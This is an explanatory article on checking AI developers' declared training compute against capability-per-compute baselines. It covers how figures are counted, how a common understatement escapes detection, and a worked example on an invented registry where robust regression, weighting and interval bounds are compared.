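# Judging AI models against compute baselines built from developers' own figures

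## How a capability-per-compute baseline works and where it becomes circular

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns by processing trillions of fragments of text and using arithmetic to adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters. Models trained with more compute generally do better on tests. The relation is regular enough for researchers to draw a baseline, a curve that shows the capability to expect from a model for a given amount of training compute.

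Baselines are useful to governments because some of them regulate AI by compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and it places further duties on the model's developer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says a developer could get around such a rule by underreporting its compute or by not disclosing a training run at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists mostly physical remedies for secret computing sites, including inspections, infrared satellite images and checks for hidden rooms in data centres.

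A baseline offers a cheaper check. The verifier tests the finished model, uses a curve of capability against compute to estimate how much training compute a model that good should have needed, and compares that estimate with the training compute the developer declared. Erben and colleagues propose this for spot checks on models that supposedly fall well below the threshold, and note that it needs no sensitive technical information. But someone must first fit the curve to models whose compute is already known, and most of what outsiders know about a model's compute comes from its developer.

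### Two ways of counting

One method counts operations from the design of the model. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

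training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For models that activate only some of their parameters on each token (mixture-of-experts models), only the active parameters count.

The other method starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that the training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so utilization for language models is usually 20% to 60%, according to Erben and colleagues. *Estimation*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% for large runs.

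The two formulas give similar estimates for Meta's Llama 2-70B. Meta trained the model's 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, so the formula based on parameters and tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta also reported about 1.72 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips. From those hours, a peak of 312 trillion operations a second per chip and an assumed utilization of 40%, Epoch AI estimates 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimates differ more for the later Llama 3-70B, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Erben and colleagues, the methods typically agree to within a factor of two.

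A factor of two is tolerable on a curve that spans many powers of ten. But agreement between the formulas is weaker evidence than it looks, because parameters, tokens, chip-hours and utilization usually all come from the same company, which could invent both sets of numbers to match. Erben and colleagues concede that cross-checking makes under-reporting harder but would not detect fraudulent reporting. Detecting fraud would require giving the authority or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

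### From many benchmarks to one scale

The other axis of the curve is capability, which researchers measure with benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). A single benchmark separates only mid-range models, because weak models all score near the bottom and strong models all score near the top. The score follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which fits such curves to training by trial and reward, describes slow growth at first, then a steep middle range, then saturation.

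Many benchmarks combined can measure a wider range of capability than one. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combines the scores of 77 openly available models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer and one recipe. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. A single average captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%. Within a family, the leading average rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation. The lines differed between families because some recipes turn compute into capability more efficiently. A verifier who draws one curve through all families is therefore averaging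 over recipes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-developed scale of this kind in current use. It grew out of the work of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and on November 4, 2026 Epoch AI announced a new version that states the uncertainty of each value with better justification. Its core is a formula from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams:

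expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fitting procedure estimates all these numbers together, which works because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example in which the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores.

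The ECI is fitted to benchmark scores alone, so a false declaration of compute cannot move a model up or down the scale. For a verifier, this is its most useful property. Developers still have some influence. They report the scores for 14 of the 59 benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they may pick flattering results or tune a model to well-known tests. It reduces these risks by running evaluations itself and taking scores from independent leaderboards. An inspectorate with access to the models could run every test itself.

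Ho and colleagues then set their capability estimates against training compute and found a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The straight line comes from older scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as a power of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion, so each equal step up the scale requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

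Researchers with only one benchmark can get a straight line too. They replace the score by its logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), which undoes the sigmoid. Substituting the equation for capability into the ECI formula gives

logit(score) = slope × (k × ln(training compute) + b − difficulty)

and this is again linear in the logarithm of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used the logit form for 809 models on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with allowances for release date and developer. Ten times the compute raised the logit by 0.79.

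### Residuals and anomalies

A model's residual is its measured capability minus the capability the baseline predicts from its declared compute. An anomaly is a positive residual large enough to justify an inquiry. Residuals can be converted into compute. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, k averages 0.168, so a residual of 0.39 corresponds to a tenfold difference in compute.

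Mertens and colleagues measured how much models differ in efficiency after allowing for compute, release period and developer. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of its compute as a model at the 10th. If that spread is roughly symmetrical, one model in ten is at least six times as efficient as the typical model, and to a verifier its developer would look like one that had declared a sixth or less of its compute. Mertens and colleagues interpret their residuals as efficiency, but an inspector could interpret the same residuals as concealed compute. The regression cannot distinguish the two, because under-reported compute and higher efficiency enter the equation in the same place.

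Hidden compute is one of several possible explanations for an anomaly. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, produces anomalies even when no reported figure is false, because the new model's compute leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scores 86% on the mathematics contest AIME 2024, while Qwen3-235B scores 85.7% with nearly 60,000 times the training compute by the paper's count. The larger model has only about 29 times as many parameters, which suggests that the count for the small model omits most of its training before distillation, as well as the teacher's training. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models for this reason when they estimate the relation between compute and capability, but a verifier can do the same only if developers admit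 to distilling.

Better methods also raise a model above the curve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. A year-old baseline would therefore flag an ordinary new model. Sudden changes of method cause larger errors. OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that its reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1 at its high setting is 0.51 above GPT-4o, which on the baseline corresponds to about twenty times the compute. If o1 is GPT-4o plus that extra training, the true increase was probably under a tenth.

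A developer can also train a model on the kind of task a benchmark uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating with leaked questions and do not consider it malpractice, but it still distorts a baseline. In charts that the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems published with the work, newer models appear to use compute more efficiently than older ones on the benchmark MMLU. Once the results are adjusted for training on the test task, old and new models follow the same scaling law. Some of what looks like progress in methods, or like concealment, may therefore result from training on the test task.

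Finally, the curve may be wrong. Ho and colleagues got values of k from 0.12 to 0.20 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and could not explain why the newest generation gave the lowest. They also warn that progress in methods may change k as well as b, in which case the rate of progress would differ between small and large training runs. They had too little data to test this in detail. A single capability score also cannot show that a model is unusually strong or weak in one area. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test with images, so a baseline that relies heavily on coding tests would show anomalies at one company and none at another.

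### Three forms of circularity

These complications would remain even if every compute figure in the data were true. Doubtful figures add another problem, because the verifier is then checking developers' declarations against a curve fitted partly to such declarations.

The data used to fit the baseline may include the suspect model's own compute figure. A least-squares fit minimizes the squared gaps between the curve and the points, so every point pulls the curve towards itself. Points at the high end of the compute range pull hardest, and the models of most concern to a treaty lie there. An understated figure therefore raises the curve near the suspect model and shrinks that model's residual. To avoid this, the curve should be fitted without the suspect model or any others from its developer. If the suspect is the largest model in the data, this means extrapolating to a level of compute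 that no remaining model has reached. A regression that gives each developer its own term, as that of Mertens and colleagues does for ten companies, is especially likely to miss understatement, because a company that understated the compute of all its models by the same factor would appear efficient and have unremarkable residuals.

Excluding the suspected developer from the baseline does not correct for understatement by the others. Developers subject to the same threshold have the same reason to understate their compute, and if they all distil from stronger models and omit the teachers' compute, their figures will all be too low even if no one lies. Suppose every developer declares a tenth of its true compute. On the logarithmic axis, all the points move left by the same distance and the fitted line moves with them. The slope k and the residuals stay the same, but b rises by 0.39 on the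 scale of Ho and colleagues. An analyst would probably attribute that rise to algorithmic progress, since better methods also raise b. The analyst could use the residuals to detect a developer that understates its compute more than the others do, but not an understatement common to all of them.

Missing figures raise a different problem. Many developers publish no compute figure and too few details for either formula, and one way to fill the gap is to work backwards from benchmark scores. The analyst fits a curve to models of known compute, finds the point on it that matches the silent model's capability, and reads off the compute. The result is an imputed figure:

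imputed compute = exp((capability − b) / k)

Putting this figure back into the baseline makes the predicted capability equal the measured capability, so the residual is zero for any model, however much compute its training actually used. Epoch AI, which has filled some gaps in its database this way, says in its guide that such estimates "should be excluded" from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute.

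Only imputation is strictly circular, because its conclusion is already among its premises. A declared figure, even a false one, is a claim about a training run rather than about benchmark scores, so other evidence can contradict it. False figures from the suspect or its peers contaminate the curve to varying degrees, but the curve will still be approximately correct if it includes enough true ones. A verifier can reduce the contamination by leaving out doubtful points or adding models whose compute it knows independently. An imputed figure is the capability score converted into units of compute, so collecting more of them adds no information about the compute actually used. If the analyst mixes in other evidence, such as the number of chips the developer owned, the figure is informative only to the extent of that evidence.

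A verifier can validly infer a suspect model's compute from its scores if the curve was fitted to other models whose compute figures did not come from their scores. The method becomes circular when the inferred figure enters the database and a later analyst treats it as an observation. This mistake is easy to make because it involves the same calculation as the valid inference. Each inferred point lies exactly on the old curve, so it pulls the new fit towards that curve and makes the scatter look smaller than it is. A threshold based on that scatter will be too tight for models whose compute was reported honestly.

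Removing imputed figures is easy if the database records whether each figure was measured, declared, estimated or imputed. Epoch AI's database has a field for the estimation method. But removing them leaves fewer models at the top of the range, where many developers disclose least. When Epoch AI plotted benchmark accuracy against estimated training compute, many of the best models of the time, including o1, were missing from the trend because it had no compute estimates for them.

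## A worked example: what false declarations do to the curve

The effect of a false declaration is easiest to follow in a registry where the true figures are there to compare, so the one used here is invented. It holds five models, A to E, from five developers. Their true training compute rises in tenfold steps from 10²³ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and they score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a test marked out of 100. If x stands for the base-10 logarithm of training compute, the scores lie exactly on the line

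expected score = 50 + 10 × (x − 24)

so ten times the compute is worth 10 points. Real scores scatter around any such line. These do not, which means that every residual below comes from a false or missing figure.

The verifier has measured the scores itself but has only the declared compute. It fits a straight line by least squares:

slope = sum of (x − mean x) × (score − mean score) ÷ sum of (x − mean x)²

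The line passes through the means of both variables. If everyone declares honestly, the means are 25 and 60, the upper sum is 40 + 10 + 0 + 10 + 40 = 100, the lower sum is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, and the verifier recovers the true slope of 10. In this example, the verifier opens an inquiry when a model scores 5 points or more above the line. If the line is the true one, a 5-point gap corresponds to understating compute by a factor of about 3.2.

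The table gives the residuals after an ordinary fit to all five models, under four patterns of false declaration.

| Model | True compute (FLOP) | Score | All five declare a third | Only E declares a tenth | D and E declare a tenth | B declares ten times too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²³ | 40 | 0 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| B | 10²⁴ | 50 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −8.0 |
| C | 10²⁵ | 60 | 0 | −2.4 | −5.4 | +2.0 |
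| D | 10²⁶ | 70 | 0 | −4.1 | +4.6 | +1.8 |
| E | 10²⁷ | 80 | 0 | +5.9 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Fitted slope | | | 10.0 | 11.8 | 13.5 | 10.2 |

### Everyone understates by the same factor

When all five developers declare only a third of their compute, the points and the line move left together by log₁₀ 3, or 0.48. The slope is still 10 and every residual is still zero, but the line is now 4.8 points higher at any compute figure.

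The false declarations put an honest newcomer at a disadvantage. If a sixth developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, declares that figure, and scores 60, it falls short of the 64.8 that the baseline predicts. Either its model looks weak or the developer appears to have exaggerated its compute threefold. If a newcomer declares only a tenth of its compute, its understatement looks smaller than it is. Its residual is 5.2 instead of 10, so the verifier would infer a 3.3-fold understatement, which is only how far it has gone beyond its peers' understatement.

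### One developer understates

If only E's developer lies, declaring 10²⁶ FLOP for a model that took 10²⁷, the mean of x falls to 24.8. The upper sum becomes 36 + 8 + 0 + 12 + 24 = 80, the lower sum becomes 3.24 + 0.64 + 0.04 + 1.44 + 1.44 = 6.8, and the slope is 80 ÷ 6.8 = 11.8. D and E now have the same declared compute but scores of 70 and 80, so the line passes between them, at 74.1. E's residual is 5.9, and D, whose developer told the truth, falls 4.1 points below the line.

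The verifier would open an inquiry, but it would underestimate the shortfall. Dividing the residual by the slope gives 5.9 ÷ 11.8 = 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, which is a 3.2-fold shortfall, while the true one is tenfold. The estimate is too low because the false figure has shrunk the residual and steepened the line used to convert it into compute.

Leaving E out of the fit cures both faults. The other four models lie on the true line, which predicts 70 for a model of 10²⁶ FLOP, so E's residual is the full 10 points and the implied shortfall is tenfold. For any straight-line fit the two residuals have a fixed relation:

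ordinary residual = (1 − leverage) × residual with the model left out

Leverage measures how strongly a point pulls the line towards itself. It equals 1/n + (x − mean x)² ÷ sum of (x − mean x)², where n is the number of models. E's leverage is 0.41, so fitting the line hides 41% of E's discrepancy. In a registry of several hundred models, the first term is negligible, but the second can still be large for a model at the far end of the compute range.

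A verifier that measures residuals in standard deviations, as statisticians usually do, would miss even this single lie. The residuals in the fit have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so E's residual is 1.3 standard deviations, below a conventional cutoff of 2.5. When a line is fitted to five points, no residual can exceed about 1.55 standard deviations, however large the lie, because a larger lie also increases the standard deviation. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) shows the same effect with five measurements of a length, one of them recorded as 63.1 instead of 6.31. The error raises the mean from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41, so the wrong value is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. Measured from the median, with a spread also based on medians, it scores more than 1,200.

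### Two developers understate

If the developers of D and E both declare a tenth of their compute, the declared exponents are 23, 24, 25, 25 and 26. The slope rises to 70 ÷ 5.2 = 13.5. E, the largest model and presumably the most important one for a treaty, has a residual of 1.2, which would imply about a fifth more compute than declared. D's residual is 4.6, just under the level for an inquiry. C has the largest residual in absolute size and appears to underperform by 5.4 points, even though its developer declared its compute honestly.

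Statisticians call the first effect masking, where outliers distort a fit so much that they no longer stand out from it. The second is swamping, where good points look like outliers. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) notes that many people find masking hard to believe because they expect bad points to stick out. It gives an industrial example of 677 metal parts for television sets. The usual distance measure showed a few isolated outliers, but a measure that resists outliers showed a whole block of deviating parts, from number 491 to number 565. Engineers at Philips then investigated what had happened on the production line.

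Leaving out one model at a time does not help much here. With E removed, the line is still fitted to D's false figure. It has a slope of 12.7 and predicts 77.3 for E, so the residual is 2.7 and E passes. Repeating this for the other models gives residuals of 6.0 for D, −7.0 for C, −2.6 for B and 5.0 for A. The verifier would correctly open an inquiry into D, but would also open one into A, whose developer has done nothing wrong, and would miss E, the largest concealed run. Each false figure helps hide the other, even if the two developers never coordinated.

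### One developer overstates

Overstated compute also distorts the curve. If B's developer declares 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that took 10²⁴, whether from vanity or because it counted abandoned runs, the declared exponents are 23, 25, 25, 26 and 27 and the slope is 90 ÷ 8.8 = 10.2. B then falls 8 points below the line. A verifier looking for hidden compute has no interest in models that score below the line, so it may never ask about B.

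But least-squares residuals always sum to zero, so the other four models' residuals must total 8 points, and each model appears to overperform by between 1.6 and 2.5 points. These residuals are too small to trigger an inquiry in this registry, but a verifier that used a stricter threshold, or added up the residuals of each country's developers, could wrongly suspect four honest companies of modest concealment. A verifier should therefore follow up large negative residuals as well, if only to keep the curve accurate.

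### A developer declares nothing

Suppose next that E's developer has declared a tenth of its compute and a sixth developer publishes a model, F, that scores 75, with no compute figure at all. An analyst fills the gap from the current baseline:

75 = 60 + 11.76 × (x − 24.8), so x = 26.08

The imputed compute for F is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the true line, a score of 75 corresponds to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so F's figure contains part of the error from E's false declaration. F's residual is zero, as it is for any imputed figure.

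Adding F to the registry also shrinks the apparent scatter. The squared residuals still add up to 58.8, but the verifier now divides that sum by 4 degrees of freedom instead of 3, so the standard deviation drops from 4.4 to 3.8 points. If E's developer later corrects its declaration and no one recomputes F's figure, F will stand about 4 points above the true line, and F's developer will look suspect even though it was honest and only kept silent.

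### Honest errors: classical and Berkson

The cases so far require someone to lie, or at least keep silent. Compute figures also contain ordinary mistakes, whose effect depends on how they arise.

Classical error is the familiar kind, in which the recorded value scatters at random around the true one. Random error in the scores would make the fitted line less certain without tilting it on average. Random error in x does tilt it, always towards the horizontal. In a large registry the fitted slope approaches the true slope multiplied by

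var(x) ÷ (var(x) + var(e))

where var(x) is the variance of the true log-compute and var(e) that of the error. This shrinkage is called attenuation. It occurs because the recorded figures spread out more widely than the true ones while the scores do not, so the same rise in score is stretched over a longer horizontal distance.

In the invented registry var(x) is 2. Errors with a standard deviation of a factor of two, about the level at which the two ways of counting compute disagree, have a variance of 0.09 and reduce the slope from 10 to 9.6. Errors of a factor of three reduce it to 9.0, and tenfold errors to 6.7. These effects are mild for such large errors because the registry spans four powers of ten. Errors would matter more if a treaty body fitted its line only to the large, recent models it worries about, as it would be tempted to do. For models spread evenly from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP,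 var(x) would be about 0.125, and threefold errors would cut the slope from 10 to 3.5. Small models that nobody would ever inspect are therefore worth keeping in the data, provided that the same line holds for them.

Sherlock, Boon and colleagues (2026), in *Does Timing Matter?*, simulated the effect with 50 data points and a true slope of 1. A fit to the error-prone values gave a slope of 0.84, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.96, which excludes the true value. When they repeated the simulation 1,000 times, the estimated slope was consistently too low and the intervals hardly widened, so an analyst could be quite confident of a wrong slope.

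A flattened line makes honest models at the top of the range look too good for their compute. With threefold errors, a model whose compute really is 10²⁷ FLOP stands 2 points above the line. Whether a verifier should correct for this depends on how accurate the suspect's compute figure is. If the suspect's declaration is as noisy as all the others, the flattened line is the right one to use, since an unusually high figure is probably high partly by mistake. If an inspector has measured the suspect's compute exactly, the verifier needs the true slope.

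Random error also adds scatter, which matters more in practice. If scores rise 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, twofold errors alone spread them by about 3 points around the line. A cutoff of 2.5 standard deviations would then be 7.5 points, so a developer could declare less than a fifth of its compute without triggering an inquiry.

In Berkson error, by contrast, the true values scatter around the recorded one, typically because someone has assigned the same value to a whole group. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* (Stram, Preston and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a nuclear accident that contaminates several islands, where researchers assign each inhabitant the average dose for their island. Individual doses vary around that average, but the variation is unrelated to the average, so a straight-line fit still gets the slope right,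 though with less precision.

Compute estimates probably contain both Berkson and classical errors. An outsider who knows how many chips a developer used and for how long, but assumes 40% utilization for every run, makes a Berkson error as long as true utilization varies around 40% for reasons unrelated to the size of the run. An outsider who misjudges the number of chips makes a classical error. A curve fitted to a database that mixes the two will show some attenuation, but the amount is hard to calculate unless the database records how each figure was produced.

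Errors in imputed figures can bias the slope, even though they resemble Berkson errors in that an analyst has assigned the values. According to *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022), the slope is unbiased only if the error is unrelated to the outcome, given the true value. An analyst who works backwards from the score breaks this condition by building the outcome into the figure. A developer also breaks it by testing its model first and then deciding what compute to declare. Keogh and White (2014) note in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* that errors of this type can bias a slope in either direction.

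The textbook correction for classical error is to divide the fitted slope by the attenuation factor, which requires an estimate of var(e). Researchers usually get this estimate by measuring the same thing twice and comparing the results. For AI models, the two measurements might be the compute count from parameters and tokens and the count from chips and hours. Their errors would have to be independent, but both counts usually rest on numbers from the same company. If the true errors were threefold and had a correlation of 0.8 across the two counts, a verifier comparing the counts would estimate errors of only about 1.6-fold. It would then correct the slope too little and set its threshold too tight.

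### Four remedies on the same registry

Removing the suspect model from the fit restored the full residual when only E's declared figure was false, but failed when D's was false too. Removing both D and E would work, since A, B and C are on the true line and D and E would then each be 10 points above it. But an evaluator would have to know which two to remove. Five models make only ten pairs, while a registry of 264 models, the size of the Epoch Capabilities Index, contains more than 10¹⁷ groups of ten.

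A common shortcut is to remove the worst offender, refit, and repeat. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces it to work by Belsley and others in 1980 and uses its own stepwise search to counter masking. In the registry, the result depends on how the verifier defines "worst". If it removes the model with the largest residual in either direction, it discards C, whose declaration is honest. The slope then rises to 14, and E falls one point below the line, so it looks like a slight underperformer. If the verifier considers only positive residuals, it removes D first, and in the next round the test with E left out gives the full 10 points. A verifier of compute declarations has good reason to prefer the one-sided rule, but it works here partly by luck, because D happened to be easier to catch than E.

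Robust regression is designed to fit a line to the majority of the points and then measure every model against it. Least trimmed squares, which Rousseeuw proposed in 1984, minimizes the sum of only the smallest h squared residuals. For five models and one predictor, the most cautious choice is h = 3. When D and E both declare a tenth of their compute, A, B and C are the only three points on a common line, so the method selects them, recovers the slope of 10, and gives D and E residuals of 10 each. It doesn't need to be told which declarations are false, and it is the most useful of the remedies that use only declarations and scores.

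The method depends on an honest majority. If C's developer also declares a tenth of its true compute, the declared exponents become 23, 24, 24, 25 and 26, and C, D and E are now the three points that agree. Least trimmed squares fits their line, so the three false declarations have zero residuals and the honest A and B fall 10 points short. The share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far is called its breakdown point. *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) proves that this share cannot exceed one half for any equivariant method, meaning one whose answer moves in step when all the data move. The paper illustrates the limit with six measurements, three of which are copies of the other three shifted by a fixed amount. The two halves look alike, so the method has no grounds for choosing between them.

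In a small registry the limit is lower. For five models, Davies and Gather's bound is two. Suppose D's developer declares about a third of its compute, 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and E's declares a tenth, 10²⁶ FLOP. Then C, D and E lie on a line with a slope of 20, while A, B and C lie on the true line with a slope of 10. Both lines fit their three models perfectly. If B scores 51 instead of 50, a trivial amount of noise, only the false line still does, and A and B appear as anomalies of 20 and 11 points. Two developers could arrange this, because each knows its own score before it declares and can choose a figure that puts its model exactly on the line. Honestly declared models can't match that fit because their scores contain noise.

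Prior knowledge offers some protection. Davies and Gather point out that an analyst who knows what range the answer must lie in can exceed the limit of one half. A verifier that knew from other evidence that ten times the compute cannot add 20 points would reject the false line.

Even a line that correctly fits most of the models does not show which developers made false declarations. Rousseeuw and Hubert use the example of a cluster of 47 stars. Among most of them, hotter stars are brighter, as expected, but four giants pull the least-squares line into a downward slope. Robust regression recovers the upward slope and flags the giants, which are correctly measured stars of a different type. A reasoning model among ordinary language models, or a distilled model among models trained from scratch, could be flagged in the same way. Rousseeuw and Hubert treat a flag as the start of an investigation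 into why the point is unusual, and a treaty body should do the same.

**Weighting by provenance.** The verifier can give doubtful figures less weight instead of discarding them. If E alone lies and its declaration gets a tenth of the weight of the others, E's residual rises from 5.9 to 9.3. If D and E both lie and both declarations get a tenth of the weight, E's residual rises from 1.2 to 7.2 and D's from 4.6 to 8.3, and both cross the level for an inquiry.

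The fit improves only because the right models were given low weights. If an outsider had measured the compute of A, B and C, and only D and E were declared, the source of each figure would justify those weights. If all five figures are declarations, they should get equal weights, which gives the original fit again. The standard statistical method of weighting each figure by the inverse of its error variance suits figures that are noisy but right on average. A deliberate understatement may have no variance at all (the developer can declare exactly a tenth every time), so a low estimated variance is no reason to trust a declaration.

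The verifier can also use a range for x instead of a single value. *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates* (2026) examines what a regression can establish when each value is known only to lie in an interval, with no assumption about why. The true value's position in the interval may depend on the value itself, as it would if developers of larger models understated more. The result is a set of possible lines.

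We can apply this to the registry in which E is the only liar, assuming that no developer overstates its compute and none understates it by more than tenfold. The true exponents then lie between 23 and 24 for A, 24 and 25 for B, 25 and 26 for C, and 26 and 27 for both D and E. The scores rise in equal steps of 10, so on any straight line the true exponents must also rise in equal steps. Only steps between two-thirds and 1 fit all five intervals, which puts the slope between 10 and 15. D's exponent is at least 26, so E's is at least 26⅔. E's developer declared 26, so it has understated its compute by a factor of at least 4.6 whichever of the possible lines is true, and the verifier can conclude this without deciding which developers to trust.

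This conclusion is so definite because the invented scores have no scatter. With real scores, the range of possible slopes would widen and might well include some consistent with E's innocence. The conclusion also depends on the tenfold cap. Without a cap, any positive slope fits the intervals, and the declarations show nothing about E. The verifier would have to justify the cap with other evidence, such as the number of chips a developer could have owned. *Sharp Identification* cites the economist Charles Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", which says that stronger assumptions make conclusions more informative but less credible. In a dispute between governments, a wide range that both sides accept may be more useful than a precise figure that one of them can dismiss.

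### Why declarations alone cannot reveal a common shift

None of these remedies helps when all five developers declare a third of their true compute, because the five points still lie on one line. Leaving out any one model, or any three, gives that same line. Least trimmed squares reveals no outliers, and any set of weights gives zero residuals. With the same tenfold cap, the bounds allow anything from complete honesty to a tenfold understatement by everyone.

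A cleverer method would not do better, and the proof takes two lines. Let a be the true height of the line, k its slope, and s the amount by which everyone understates log-compute, so that true x = declared x + s. Then

score = a + k × (declared x + s) + noise

score = (a + k × s) + k × declared x + noise

The verifier observes scores and declared x. The quantities a and s enter only through the sum a + k × s, so the data can determine that sum but not a or s separately. In statistical terms, a and s are not identified. In the registry, a height of 50 at 10²⁴ FLOP with a threefold understatement gives the same data as a height of 54.8 with complete honesty, so no test on those data can tell the two cases apart. Adding more models that follow the same practice does not help, because each one is another observation of the same sum.

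The same holds for an understatement that grows steadily with size. Let A's developer be honest, and let the others understate by factors of 1.3, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5, so that the declared exponents run from 23 to 26.6 in steps of 0.9. The points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 11.1, and every residual is again zero. The verifier would conclude that compute yields more capability than it does. Keogh and White write the general form for dietary surveys, where people misreport what they eat:

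reported value = constant shift + multiplier × true value + random error

Asking the same people again cannot reveal the shift or the multiplier, because they misreport in the same way the second time. The paper recommends repeating the analysis with a range of plausible values instead. A verifier could do the same by publishing its list of anomalies under the assumption that everyone has understated by a factor of two, then five, then ten. Applying the same factor to everyone leaves the list of anomalies among the declarers unchanged, but it changes the estimate of each declarer's compute.

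A common shift can occur without a conspiracy or even a lie. Stram and colleagues discuss the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, which reconstructed radiation doses to people living near a plutonium site in Washington State about four decades after their exposure began. If the researchers had misjudged the total amount of radioactive iodine released, every participant's dose would have been wrong together. An assumed utilization can cause the same kind of error for AI models. If outsiders assume 40% for every run and developers typically achieve 30%, all the estimates are a third too high and the line sits 1.2 points too low, yet each model's residual looks fine.

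Tracking the line over time doesn't settle whether the declarations are false either. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress, if every developer suddenly understated its compute by a factor of three, the change would look like seven months of ordinary improvement.

Breaking the tie requires evidence that does not come from the developers. *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (2018) shows for clinical studies that auditing a subset of the records is enough to identify errors that do not average out to zero. In the registry, if the slope were already certain, one anchor would be enough, meaning one model whose compute the verifier knows independently. A model known to have taken 10²⁵ FLOP that scores 60 would lie 4.8 points below the declared line, exposing the threefold understatement. Detecting an understatement that grows with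 size would require at least two anchors, far apart in compute.

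## Epoch AI's model database: filling in compute that was not disclosed

Epoch AI's database is the main outside source of compute figures. In late November 2026 it covered 3,731 models and had a training compute figure for 1,429 of them, or 38%. Our World in Data charts the figures for notable models. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, points out that most of these figures are indirect estimates and only a few come from the companies. About half of the models, mostly the leading ones, are missing from the chart, according to Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. One reason is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

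Anyone who fits a baseline to public data therefore relies heavily on Epoch AI's estimates. Whether any of them can serve as anchors depends on how Epoch AI obtained them.

### Reported figures, operation counts and hardware

If a developer publishes a compute figure, Epoch AI enters it in the database. Otherwise, it prefers to count operations from the model's design and data. It uses hardware details only when it can't do this, because hardware estimates usually require an assumption about utilization. Epoch AI knows the number of chips for 860 models and the training time for 558, but has its preferred measure of utilization for only 63.

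Epoch AI illustrates operation counting with *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Adding up the layers gives 3.1 × 10⁸ operations to pass one token forward. The researchers trained the model for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, and the backward pass triples the cost:

25,000 × 300,000 × 3 × 3.1 × 10⁸ = 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

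The shortcut of counting six operations per parameter per token would give 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for this model's 213 million parameters. That is 37% too high, because nearly a third of the parameters are in lookup tables for words, which need no arithmetic.

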